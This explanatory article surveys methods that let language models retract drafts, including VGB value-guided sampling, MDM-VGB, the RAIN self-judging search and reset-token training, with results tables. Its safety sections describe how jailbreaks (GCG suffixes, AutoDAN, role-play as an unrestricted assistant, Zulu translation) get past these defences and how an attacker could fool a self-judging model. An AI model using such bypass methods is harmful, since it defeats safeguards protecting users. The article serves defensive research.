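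The method comes from 1989 work by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum, who wanted to pick a random solution to a set of logical constraints, given only approximate counts of how many solutions each partial assignment still allowed. Earlier methods amplified the errors in these counts, and Sinclair and Jerrum's random walk avoided this. Their walk is the special case of VGB in which the base model is uniform and the reward is 0 or 1, since the value of a prefix is then the fraction of its completions that are solutions.

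A uniform limit on errors is hard for a trained network to meet, so the second theorem limits only the average, over prefixes drawn from the target, of the ratio of estimated to true values and of the inverse ratio. It also drops the assumption that the final reward is known. Under these weaker assumptions, the bound rises to about H⁵ steps, and the theorem guarantees only coverage. VGB produces each response with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability, except for a set of responses that together hold at most a share δ of the target's probability. For H = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 1/38,400, so the guarantee is loose, but it rules out the exponential shortfalls of forward-only sampling in the two examples.

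Even this average condition differs from what training usually provides. Training makes a value function accurate on text the base model often writes, but the target may concentrate on text the base model rarely writes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee such coverage from only a small average error over the base model's own responses.

### Why this does not contradict the result on search

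Azarmehr and colleagues showed that errors of 10% in a checker's estimates can ruin a search, while VGB tolerates errors of 100%. The more important reason for this gap is that the checkers estimate different things. Azarmehr and colleagues also measured how close an algorithm comes to the smallest possible number of steps, whereas VGB only has to sample responses in the right proportions, in time that grows as a power of their length. This difference in goals can't fully explain the gap, because an algorithm that samples acceptable responses also finds one.

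In the search problem, the checker estimates the number of steps remaining. With the target 300 levels down, one level of progress changes that number by about a third of a percent, so a 10% error can hide it. In VGB, the checker estimates the value of a partial response. Suppose a model chooses among 1,024 equally likely tokens at each level, and only one complete response earns a reward. A correct token multiplies the value by 1,024, and a wrong token reduces it to zero. An estimate within a factor of two of the true value still separates correct tokens from wrong ones, because it must be zero wherever the true value is zero.

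VGB's assumption therefore requires a much more informative checker than "within 10%" does in the search problem. VGB can also fail badly when the permitted error is a fixed amount instead of a factor. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is acceptable, and the checker gives a value of 0 to every prefix of up to 20 digits. Its error is at most about one in a million for any non-empty prefix, because the true values are so small. But an algorithm must guess the first 21 digits correctly, with a chance of about one in two million, before it receives any estimate other than 0.

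Even with exact values, an algorithm that looks for the highest reward can miss it. Suppose a model writes 20 random binary digits. If the first is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, which has probability 1/1,024, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is higher after a 1, so beam search discards every draft that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 drafts. Sampling from the target produces a response with reward 1 a third of the time.

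### Tests with trained value functions

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained small networks on the three-letter task, with strings of 5 to 10 letters. Both methods used the true reward at the last letter, so every response was acceptable and the methods could differ only in how often they produced each one. VGB came closer to the target proportions than forward-only sampling, particularly on longer strings. With plenty of training data, VGB's step count grew roughly as H², as the theory predicts, but with little data it could grow much faster.

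A second task reproduces the late-noticing problem. In one version, the base model writes eight to ten blocks of five digits. The first four digits of each block are random, and the fifth is 0 if those four contain an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. The model earns a reward only if every block ends in 0. The fourth digit already settles the outcome, but whether a count is odd or even is hard for a network to learn, and the outcome is obvious only at the fifth digit. Until the network learns the rule, forward-only sampling gets half the blocks wrong and completes eight in a row only once in 256 attempts. VGB can back out of the current block and keep the earlier ones. At this stage of training, it took fewer steps and less computing time than forward-only sampling, and its lead grew with the number of blocks.

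For the bracket task, they trained a transformer on strings made mostly of square brackets and gave it an opening of 16 round ones. Each method wrote 3,000 completions, without access to the true reward:

| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Forward-only sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 4 candidates for each token | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
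| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Choosing the best candidate for each token gave high accuracy but little variety. VGB was nearly as accurate and much more varied, but took 23 times as many steps as forward-only sampling. Adding momentum, which makes the walk tend to continue in its current direction, cut VGB's steps to a fifth. But in a separate test of proportions, plain VGB did better than forward-only sampling and the momentum version did not.

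The simplest alternative is to rerun the base model until it produces a correct string, which gives exactly the right proportions. At 2.8% accuracy, this takes about 607 steps per correct completion, compared with about 422 for VGB. Across 12 difficult openings, with the true reward available at the end, VGB took fewer steps than rerunning on 10, and at best a little under half as many. These counts exclude training the value function, which for the opening in the table used 10,000 sampled completions, of which about 280 would already have been correct. VGB's advantage should be larger on longer strings, because the number of steps needed for rerunning grows exponentially with length, but this test used short ones.

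In the test-case task, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, had to write a valid test for the list-appending function described earlier. VGB matched the target distribution of list lengths better than forward-only sampling, with an error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) against 92.2 (standard error 6.6). Forward-only sampling came slightly closer to the target mix of data types, though the difference was within the standard error. The two methods produced almost the same share of distinct tests, 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for forward-only sampling.

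The result also depended on the value function's input. VGB produced more valid tests than forward-only sampling when that input was the average of the model's internal activations over the draft, but not when it was only the activations for the latest token.

VGB can work without a trained value function. In the last test, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 ordinary attempts. The common approach, blocking any token that breaks the rule, forces the model into odd continuations, such as a story about buying "two hamburgars". For VGB, the researchers used a crude estimate that is zero once an "e" appears and otherwise depends only on the number of tokens left. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent over a wide range of settings.

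### Stopping at the first complete response

The theorems describe a walk that runs for a set number of steps and may pass through many complete responses. In the experiments, VGB stops at the first complete response it reaches. This saves a lot of time, but the exact cancellation no longer applies.

In the two-letter example, the walk goes from the root to "a" with probability 0.6 and then completes a response with probability 0.4, a combined probability of 0.24. It goes to "b" with probability 0.4 and then completes a response with probability 0.5, for 0.20. Otherwise it returns to the root and starts again. The first complete response starts with "a" with probability 0.24/0.44, or 54.5%. Forward-only sampling gives 60% and the target is 50%, so the shortcut removes a little over half of the bias. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can distort the output, but they leave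 measuring the trade-off to later work.

### Changing any position in a draft

VGB can remove only the latest token. To correct the third token of a 30-token draft, it must first delete the 27 after it, even if they are all good. Masked diffusion models, which start with every position hidden and reveal tokens in any order, allow more selective correction. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) introduces MDM-VGB, which lets the walk hide any token again while keeping the rest.

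Copying the original weights would not work, because a response has far more half-finished versions than complete ones. A 20-token response has 184,756 versions with ten tokens visible, so the walk would spend almost all its time on half-finished versions. Jeon and colleagues correct for this by scaling the weights according to how many tokens are visible. They also add a setting, λ, that makes the walk more likely to hide a token when the estimated value without it is high. Raising λ directs the walk towards suspicious tokens, but a very high λ makes the walk too rigid.

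Jeon and colleagues prove that if the final reward is exact, a version that changes one token at a time produces complete responses in exactly the target proportions over the long run. The time bound again grows as the square of the length, multiplied by (M/m)^(2λ), where M and m are the largest and smallest estimates for unfinished drafts. This extra factor disappears when λ is zero. Although they consider limits on the estimates a mild assumption, the bound can become exponential in the length when λ is above zero. This is because, on a task like the three-letter one, the true value of an almost empty draft shrinks exponentially with length, and an accurate estimate must shrink with it.

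In experiments, the momentum version did best. Both MDM-VGB versions were allowed at most as many steps as best-of-16. For molecules and DNA, success meant reaching the top 5% of the base model's usual scores. For proteins, it meant reproducing a given structural fragment to within one ångström.

| Method | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
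| Best-of-16 | 99.3% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Guided, never hiding tokens again | 86.9% | 39.1% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| MDM-VGB | 92.0% | 61.3% | 41.1% | 62.0% |
| MDM-VGB with momentum | 100.0% | 90.6% | 70.5% | 82.0% |

Going back helped on all four tasks, since both MDM-VGB versions beat the guided method that never goes back. Without momentum, however, MDM-VGB did worse than best-of-16 on three of the tasks, and on Sudoku it did slightly worse than the base model. The Sudoku verifier checks only whether the grid breaks a rule so far, so it accepts many grids that have no solution.

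The walk can also start from a finished response and repair it. On incorrect bracket strings, MDM-VGB repaired 99.4% with an average of 30 moves, while the left-to-right walk repaired 25.6% with an average of 128. Adding momentum raised the left-to-right walk's repair rate to 80.9%. In the three scientific tasks, repairing a poor response gave better results than starting again, by 1.9 percentage points for molecules, 18.0 for DNA and 15.7 for proteins. Jeon and colleagues have not yet tested the method on mathematics or programming benchmarks, and they name the resources needed to train good verifiers for long sequences and large vocabularies as a key limitation.

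### Images and robot paths

Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extend the walk to models whose output is continuous, such as images or robot paths. These models start from random noise and remove it in stages, so the walk moves forward by removing noise and back by adding it. The verifier's estimates guide moves between the noisy stages, while the last stage before a clean output uses only the true reward. Verifier errors therefore cancel as they do in text, and the clean outputs appear in the right proportions in the long run.

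In this setting, the steps that add noise must also be the exact statistical reverse of the steps that remove it, which a trained model may achieve only approximately. Any mismatch can bias the final distribution, but the bias vanishes as the mismatch shrinks. The proof of how fast the walk converges assumes that every reward is above some positive minimum, so it does not cover tasks where unacceptable outputs score zero.

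A continuous space has infinitely many possible next states, so the software must choose from a small pool of candidates. Jeon and Tao point out that drawing a completely new pool after every move can bias the result, so they include the previous state in the pool for the return move. Rohatgi and colleagues faced a similar problem with large vocabularies. They drew 32 new candidate tokens at each step, which approaches the exact rule only as the number of candidates grows.

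On problems simple enough to calculate the correct answer, the continuous version recovered the target distribution despite verifier errors, unlike rival verifier-based samplers. Jeon and Tao also built a search version for a fixed computing budget and tested it on image generation and on planning for several robots. Image rewards kept rising with more computation after methods that only remove noise had levelled off. Because this version looks for high rewards, its gains are evidence that going back helps a search. The evidence that the method produces outputs in the right proportions comes from the problems with calculable answers.

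## RAIN: a frozen model judges its own drafts and rewinds

VGB needs an estimate of each draft's value, usually from a separately trained network. An earlier method, *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), gets its estimate from the language model itself. It uses rewindable auto-regressive inference, a tree search in which the model writes a little way ahead, judges whether the text is harmful, and rewinds before committing to anything. The model is frozen, meaning its weights never change. Li and colleagues tested the method on models from 2023 or earlier, mostly from Meta's LLaMA family, and presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

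Developers usually make a model safer through further training, often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches the model to produce the kinds of response people prefer. RLHF needs many human judgements and a lot of computing power. Li and colleagues start from another group's hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its initial training, and later training mainly teaches it which kind of response to give. If so, software could select the right kind of response during generation, provided the model can recognise harm in text it has just written.

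### One round of the search

The search starts from a root, which consists of the prompt and all the text committed so far. The model first samples several short continuations of the root, each a few tokens long. Each round then has five steps:

1. The software follows the most promising branch, piece by piece, until it reaches the end of what the model has written there.
2. The model reads the text up to that point and labels it harmless or harmful.
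3. The software updates the scores of every piece along the branch.
4. The model samples several continuations of the branch for later rounds to explore.
5. The software rewinds to the root but keeps the tree and its scores.

After a minimum number of rounds, the search stops if the most-visited piece next to the root has a high enough score. Otherwise it goes on until it reaches a maximum number. The software then adds the most-visited piece to the response and begins a new search from there. (Li and colleagues' main text describes using the visit counts as probabilities for the next piece, but their pseudocode simply takes the most-visited one.)

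RAIN therefore rewinds only before it commits a piece to the response, so it cannot repair a mistake that becomes apparent only beyond the stretch it has searched. But a chat service could show each piece as soon as RAIN commits it, without having to withdraw it later.

RAIN uses the model's own label as the process verifier. It prompts the model to label the assistant's response as harmful or harmless by choosing between two options, A and B. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. Some models tend to pick option A whatever it stands for, so RAIN runs the prompt twice, with the options swapped the second time, and averages the scores. If the model picks A both times, the response scores 0.

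The value v of a piece is the average score of all the judged texts that begin with it. If the model has judged "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense", the value of "Robbing is" is the average of those two scores. This is only a rough substitute for a value function, because v averages over unfinished texts and the search visits promising branches more often.

### Choosing a branch

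At each fork, the software picks the piece with the highest total of

v + c · u, where u = p · √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all the pieces at that fork. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours pieces it has rarely tried. Li and colleagues use c = 2. They adapted the rule from PUCT, which Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Before any visits, u is zero for every piece, and the search starts with the most probable one.

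Suppose piece A has p = 0.6, v = −1 and 3 visits, while piece B has p = 0.3, v = 0.5 and 1 visit. N is 4, so √N is 2. For A, u = 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.3, and for B, u = 0.3 × 2 / 2 = 0.3. The totals are −1 + 2 × 0.3 = −0.4 for A and 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 for B. The software explores B, although the model was twice as likely to write A.

If the next text under B scores −1, B's value drops to −0.25 and its total to about 0.2. An untried piece C with a probability of 0.1 now has a total of about 0.45, so the search tries C next. RAIN thus gradually moves from what the model would most likely write towards what the model judges harmless. If all the pieces at a fork have low values and similar meanings, the software adds another piece.

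### Borrowing scores from similar text

A single judgement can also change the scores of pieces that the search has not visited. Li and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, a small separate model, to turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a neighbouring piece is similar enough to the one just judged, it receives part of the same evidence:

new v = (v · n + γ · s · r) / (n + γ · s)

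new n = n + γ · s

Here r is the new score, s is the similarity and γ is a discount of at most 1.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the model has scored "To rob a bank" at −1. "For robbing" is an untried alternative to "To rob", with a similarity of 0.5, and γ is 1. They print a new value of −0.5 for "For robbing", but their formula gives (0 + 0.5 × −1) / (0 + 0.5) = −1 and counts this as half a visit. Under the formula, an untried piece takes on the full score of the similar piece, and the similarity affects only how quickly later scores outweigh it. The experiments use γ = 0.2, so the same score would count as a tenth of a visit. One direct score of +1 would then raise the value from −1 to 0.82.

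### Harmful answers

The main test used sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with GPT-4 judging the final responses. For comparison, Li and colleagues had some of the models write 500 independent responses to each question and select the best one themselves, a form of best-of-N. The table shows the share of harmless responses for each method and the accuracy of the model's own harm labels, measured against GPT-4's.

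| Model | Accuracy of own labels | Ordinary generation | Best of 500 | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | – | 98.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

On LLaMA 30B, RAIN cut the share of harmful responses from 17.8% to 3.0%. At 7B, the share fell by only about five percentage points. The percentages for the 7B and 30B models are all consistent with a test of 202 questions, so the drop at 7B would be ten or eleven responses. With GPT-neo, an older and smaller model, RAIN did no better than ordinary generation. It also made the responses of small models slightly less helpful, but this effect shrank as the models grew.

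Ten people checked the result for LLaMA-2 13B by rating responses without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated 89.5% of the ordinary responses harmless and 96.6% of RAIN's. GPT-4 rated a slightly higher share of both harmless, and the gain was again about seven points.

Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA 30B with RLHF and, separately, with a version that uses AI feedback. They found RAIN's harmlessness comparable to that of both trained models. More recent evidence is less favourable to steering a model during generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) compares several such methods with further training and finds that a safety-focused form of RLHF best balances helpfulness and harmlessness.

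### How much can a weak judge contribute?

The 7B models label text correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and RAIN helps them little. However, a model's labeling accuracy does not fully predict how much RAIN helps it. LLaMA-2 13B is right only 61% of the time, yet RAIN removed about four fifths of its harmful responses, roughly the same share as for LLaMA 30B.

Averaging may explain this, because the value of a piece combines many judgements. If each judgement were independently right 61% of the time, a majority of 25 would be right about 87% of the time. If each were right 52% of the time, the majority would be right only 58% of the time. Each judgement in a real search concerns a different continuation, but the judgements probably still share many errors, so averaging will help less than this.

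The lack of averaging may also help explain why the best of 500 did so badly. Choosing the top-rated response favours any that the judge has mistakenly rated highly, whereas RAIN commits to a piece only after repeated visits. Li and colleagues instead blame the enormous number of possible texts, but 82% of LLaMA 30B's single responses were already harmless, so 500 attempts at a question should usually include at least one harmless response. The more likely problem is that the model often failed to pick it.

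The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues compare them with random guessing, but a judge that labelled everything harmless would be right on 82% of LLaMA 30B's ordinary responses, slightly more than the 81% in the table. The figures also combine missed harm and false alarms, which affect the search differently. A miss can let a harmful piece through, while a false alarm wastes time or steers the model away from a useful answer.

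It is also unclear how much of the small gain at 7B, if any, comes from the judge. The selection rule favours probable text, which alone could change how often a model writes something harmful. Running RAIN with random labels would separate the two effects. Botta and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave their code-writing system a verifier whose output was random.

RAIN's results on film reviews suggest that small models were limited mainly by how well they could judge their own drafts. The model had to continue a review so that it came out positive, and it judged the sentiment of its own drafts. RAIN raised the share of positive reviews from 62.1% to 82.1% for LLaMA 7B, four times its gain on harmlessness with the same model. The share rose from 72.5% to 94.4% for Alpaca 7B and from 64.4% to 89.1% for Vicuna 7B, both versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. A small model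 can probably judge whether a review is positive more easily than whether an answer is harmful.

Truthfulness is harder to improve, since a model can reject a false statement only if it has some information against it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, RAIN raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 68.5% to 72.8% for LLaMA-2-chat 13B. Without RAIN, the model answered that platypuses and echidnas have no backbone, while with RAIN it correctly answered that all mammals have one. When asked about the effects of a circle of salt, the model without RAIN described protection from negative energies. With RAIN, it denied that salt has magical properties, but also claimed that nobody can use it to make a circle.

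RAIN also has the model judge fragments, whose meaning may not be clear yet. "To rob a bank" could begin a set of instructions or a warning about prison sentences. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) finds that reward models, which are trained to score responses, remain accurate on unfinished text if it ends with a complete unit of meaning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* links the poor results of one token-by-token method to its use of a reward model trained only on full responses. RAIN's judge is a prompted model rather than a reward model, but it may also do better if it checks only at the ends of such units.

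### Attacks that ignore the judge

Li and colleagues also tested RAIN against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to find tokens that make a harmful response more likely. In one test, the attack produced a separate string for each model and request. In the other, it produced a single string using Vicuna 7B and 13B, which the researchers then tried on all three sizes of Vicuna. The table gives the attack success rates:

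| Test | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate strings, ordinary generation | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Separate strings, RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Single string, ordinary generation | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Single string, RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

RAIN again protected larger models better, but Vicuna 33B still gave harmful responses to about one in five requests that contained adversarial strings made for it.

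A further test on LLaMA-2-chat 13B removed RAIN's refinements one after another. The attack success rate was 19% with the full method, 22% without the similarity update, 25% after also removing the extra pieces at unpromising forks, and 27% after also removing the preference for rarely tried pieces. The refinements therefore account for eight points of the reduction in attack success, and the rest comes from the basic loop of searching, judging and rewinding.

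The attack optimised its strings against ordinary generation. Li and colleagues do not claim robustness against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Someone attacking RAIN could look for a string that makes the model write a harmful answer and then label it harmless. The judge is the same model that the string has already misled, and the string is still in its input. The reported success rates are therefore weak evidence of how RAIN would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

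### Time

On the sensitive questions, RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues note that the overhead is smaller for larger and safer models. One reason is that the search can stop early when the model already tends to write text that it judges harmless.

The researchers count writing 500 responses as taking 500 times as long as writing one, so by their measure RAIN did better than best-of-N in less than a hundredth of the time. However, they did not test best-of-N with few enough responses to match RAIN's time. A service can also write independent responses in parallel, while each round of RAIN must wait for the previous one. They suggest that developers could avoid RAIN's delay by using it to generate safe responses and then training the model on them.

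### RAIN in other researchers' tests

In *DIESEL*, Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) ran RAIN on three chat models under four attacks. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate without a defence, then with RAIN.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7% → 4% | 65% → 44% | 90% → 76% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 25% | 93% → 75% | 69% → 36% |
| DeepInception | 5% → 3% | 44% → 38% | 54% → 33% |
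| Adaptive | 93% → 92% | 88% → 78% | 91% → 88% |

RAIN lowered GCG's success rate against Vicuna 7B by 14 points, the same drop as in the original paper. It was much less effective against Adaptive, an attack other researchers had developed to break safety-trained models.

Ganon and colleagues' own method, DIESEL, does not rewind, but it did better than RAIN in 11 of the 12 cases. At each step, it compares the five most likely next tokens and favours those that keep the text's meaning far from a list of forbidden topics. If none of them is safe enough, it stops and refuses. It took at most about twice as long as ordinary generation. Its main weakness, which rewinding addresses, is that it cannot withdraw a token that seemed safe when it was chosen but becomes unsafe in combination with a later one.

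RAIN was far slower in these tests than in the original ones, taking 20 times as long as ordinary generation with Llama 3, 9 times with Mistral and 23 times with Vicuna. Ganon and colleagues suspect this is because chat models write longer responses than the models Li and colleagues timed. But longer responses also slow ordinary generation, so length alone doesn't explain a higher ratio. Small models may also need more rounds before any piece reaches the required score, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the overhead falls as models become larger and safer.

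*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RAIN on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. Across nine sets of attack prompts, RAIN reduced the average success rate from 23.7% to 8.3%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose only from 0.1% to 1.1%. About 60% of the reduction came from a single random-search attack, whose success rate dropped from 83% to zero. RAIN had little effect on role-playing prompts that tell the model to act as an unrestricted assistant, which succeeded 42.8% of the time without it and 39.7% with it. One possible reason is that the role-play that gets the model to answer also gets it to judge the answer acceptable.

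Yin and colleagues report that RAIN added only 24% to the response time. This is surprisingly little for a method that writes and judges several alternatives for every piece, so their version probably searched much less than the original. They also set the temperature to zero for the timing runs, which makes a model choose the same continuation every time. If this setting applied to RAIN's sampling too, the search had no real alternatives. Their own defence, which checks the request instead of rewinding the response, had an average attack success rate of 3.3% and added 5% to the response time.

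Self-judgement has limits in newer models too. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, tests a different self-evaluation defence on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on average, and the most successful attack worked 44% of the time. When the model was given a simple reminder to behave safely instead, the average fell to 6.4%, but the model refused 22% of safe requests in a separate test, compared with 5.2% with self-evaluation.

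### Tree search with a separate judge

Even with a better judge, tree search is not necessarily the best use of computing power. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, and compared search methods at equal amounts of computation. Their attack forced each response to begin with ten tokens of a harmful answer. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, best-of-N reduced the attack success rate to around 50%, compared with about 70% for beam search and about 80% for Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses branches much as RAIN does.

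These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that RAIN easily beats the best of 500 responses. The tests differ in their attacks, models and search methods, but the judge probably matters most. LLaMA 30B had trouble picking a harmless response even from 500, so generating more helped little. A dedicated classifier can make better use of independent responses, and best-of-N calls it only once per response, while a tree search calls it for every branch it considers. When Qiu and colleagues increased the number of branches in beam search from two to four, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but the search took 2.6 times as much computation.

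They therefore trained a version of the classifier that scores every possible next token in a single call. With it, their tree search did considerably better than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. However, the tree search is a form of beam search, so the improvement came from more efficient checking rather than from rewinding.

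## The [RESET] token: training a model to discard an unsafe start

RAIN does not change the model's weights, but it requires many extra judgements during every response. Zhang and colleagues instead train the model to detect an unsafe opening as it writes, without a separate judge, and to retract it with a reset token, which hides everything before it from the user.

Most safety training tries to prevent unsafe text, but no training set covers every way of phrasing a harmful request. Earlier researchers got GPT-4 to answer such requests by encoding them or translating them into Zulu. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a model can judge a response's safety more easily once part of the response exists.

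### One reset, back to the beginning

The model writes its output in one pass, and the software looks for the reset token afterwards. Because the discarded opening stays in the context, the software doesn't have to restore an earlier state.

The design assumes at most one reset per response. Earlier work used a backspace token, which deletes the token before it and can occur any number of times. Training then has to treat writing as a series of edits to a changing draft, which does not obviously fit standard methods. With a single reset, the whole output, including the discarded part, is an ordinary string with one unusual token. Zhang and colleagues also found that the text after a reset was almost always safe on ordinary harmful requests, so a second reset seemed unnecessary. If a model does reset twice, the software keeps only the text after the last reset.

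Restarting from the beginning also avoids having to choose how far back to go. It suits requests the model should refuse, because the opening contains nothing worth keeping, but it is wasteful when only a small part of a good answer is at fault. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then one offensive comment.

### Fine-tuning on unsafe openings

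Safety datasets often contain a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, ignores the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues use it to show the model when to reset. They cut the unsafe response at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labels the remaining opening unsafe. The opening must be long enough to contain a sign of harm but short enough that the model doesn't learn to waste tokens before resetting.

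Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the safe response and y⁻ the unsafe one. Training minimises the average of

−log P(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x)

The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then write the safe response. The second teaches it to write the safe response straight away. Training raises the probability of the text to the left of each bar. The unsafe opening appears only to the right, as context, so the loss never trains the model to write it.

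Fine-tuning alone had little effect. On the 1,033 harmful requests described below, Meta's Llama 3 8B reset 0.2% of the time, or about twice, and Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B reset 2.4% of the time. Compared with fine-tuning without resets, the share of unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 4.8% for Llama and from 10.6% to 9.0% for Gemma.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the rarity of resets, which another of their tests may explain. When they started the response with a compliant phrase and let the model continue, the fine-tuned Llama reset 66.7% of the time. The training examples also supply the opening, so the model had apparently learned to abandon unsafe openings written for it but seldom abandoned its own.

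### Preference pairs for and against resetting

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model two responses to a prompt and trains it to favour one over the other. The researchers built two kinds of pair:

| Purpose | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage useful resets | unsafe opening, reset, safe response | the full unsafe response |
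| Discourage needless resets | the full safe response | safe opening, reset, unsafe response |

DPO also avoids rewarding the unsafe opening. It compares how much the log-probability of each response has changed since the start of this stage. The log-probability of a response is that of its opening plus that of the rest given the opening. In the first kind of pair, both responses share the same opening, so its contribution cancels, leaving only the choice between resetting and carrying on. Fine-tuning had included examples of resetting, but had not compared it with continuing.

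Neither kind of pair directly discourages the model from starting unsafely, as a plain preference for the safe response over the unsafe one would. In the second kind, the rejected response resets needlessly and ends in unsafe text, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe text without learning to avoid harmless but pointless resets. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would penalise replacing one safe response with another, but leave it out for simplicity.

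After this stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the harmful requests and Gemma on 60.6%. The training data contained 12,260 pairs of general responses and 1,367 pairs about safety. In early trials, an equal mix of the two made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

### Results on harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues started from versions of Llama and Gemma without the developers' safety training, because it would have obscured the effect of their own training. They trained the comparison models in the same two stages on the same data, but without resets. All the models responded to 1,033 harmful requests from four public collections, always choosing the most probable token, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the responses. MT-Bench measures helpfulness from 1 to 10, using conversations that include writing and mathematics.

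| Model | Unsafe, no resets | Unsafe, with resets | MT-Bench, no resets | MT-Bench, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |

Llama's unsafe responses fell from 54 to 15. Gemma's fell from 112 to 63, with most of the improvement on one collection, StrongREJECT. On another, SimpleSafetyTests, Gemma's unsafe responses rose from 5 to 8 out of 100. The researchers report no loss of helpfulness, although Gemma's score fell a little.

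In the abstract of their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Zhang and colleagues call Llama four times safer, with an improvement from 6.1% to 1.5%. The paper's results give Llama a baseline of 5.2%, not 6.1%, so the improvement is about three and a half times. The 6.1% matches Gemma's result with resets, so it may be a copying error.

The result would have been more convincing with a grader other than Llama Guard 2. This classifier filtered the safety data for all the models, but it also selected the unsafe openings that taught the reset models when to reset. The reset models may therefore have learned to avoid what this particular classifier flags as unsafe.

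Resets helped more when the models sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the token distribution unmodified. Llama's share of unsafe responses rose from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. Gemma's rose from 10.8% to 25.2% without resets and from 6.1% to 7.6% with them. Sampling sometimes draws a compliant first word that the model did not rank first, and a model that can reset has a chance to recover from it.

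A reset model writing one response was safer than the models without resets were with best-of-2, where the model writes two responses and a classifier picks the safer one. Resetting also usually takes fewer tokens, because the model discards only an opening instead of a full response.

A malicious user can also sample repeatedly and keep the worst response. With ten attempts per request, Llama gave at least one unsafe response to 66% of requests without resets and 16% with them. For Gemma, resets lowered the rate from more than 80% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues consider even the lower rates far from what users would expect of a safe system.

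### False alarms and delay

Llama without resets answered only about 5% of the requests unsafely, yet the model trained to reset emitted [RESET] on half of them. Some of these resets may have followed unsafe openings that the other model would not have written, but many were false alarms. In one example, the model had already refused with the film quotation "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave", but it reset and refused again in plainer language.

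A false alarm of this kind delays the answer but does not make it less useful. On harmful requests, resets added an average delay of about a second and reduced the number of useful tokens delivered per second by about 12%. On ordinary requests, resets were rare enough that they barely affected throughput and added only a small delay.

In a chat service the wait could be much longer. A reset can come at any point and removes everything before it, so hiding every reset would mean buffering the whole response.

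An operator can make resets rarer without retraining by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score before scores are converted into probabilities. Subtracting 5, which divides the odds of a reset by about 148, removed most of the delay and throughput loss while keeping safety at a similar level, so the model must have given a high probability to most of the resets that mattered for safety.

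Subtracting 20 divides the odds of a reset by nearly 500 million. This doubled the share of unsafe responses to about 3%, still below the 5.2% for the model without resets. Either the model favoured some resets so strongly that it still produced them despite this penalty, or the training also made it safer in some other way. A test that blocked the token completely would distinguish these explanations.

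### A classifier at every token

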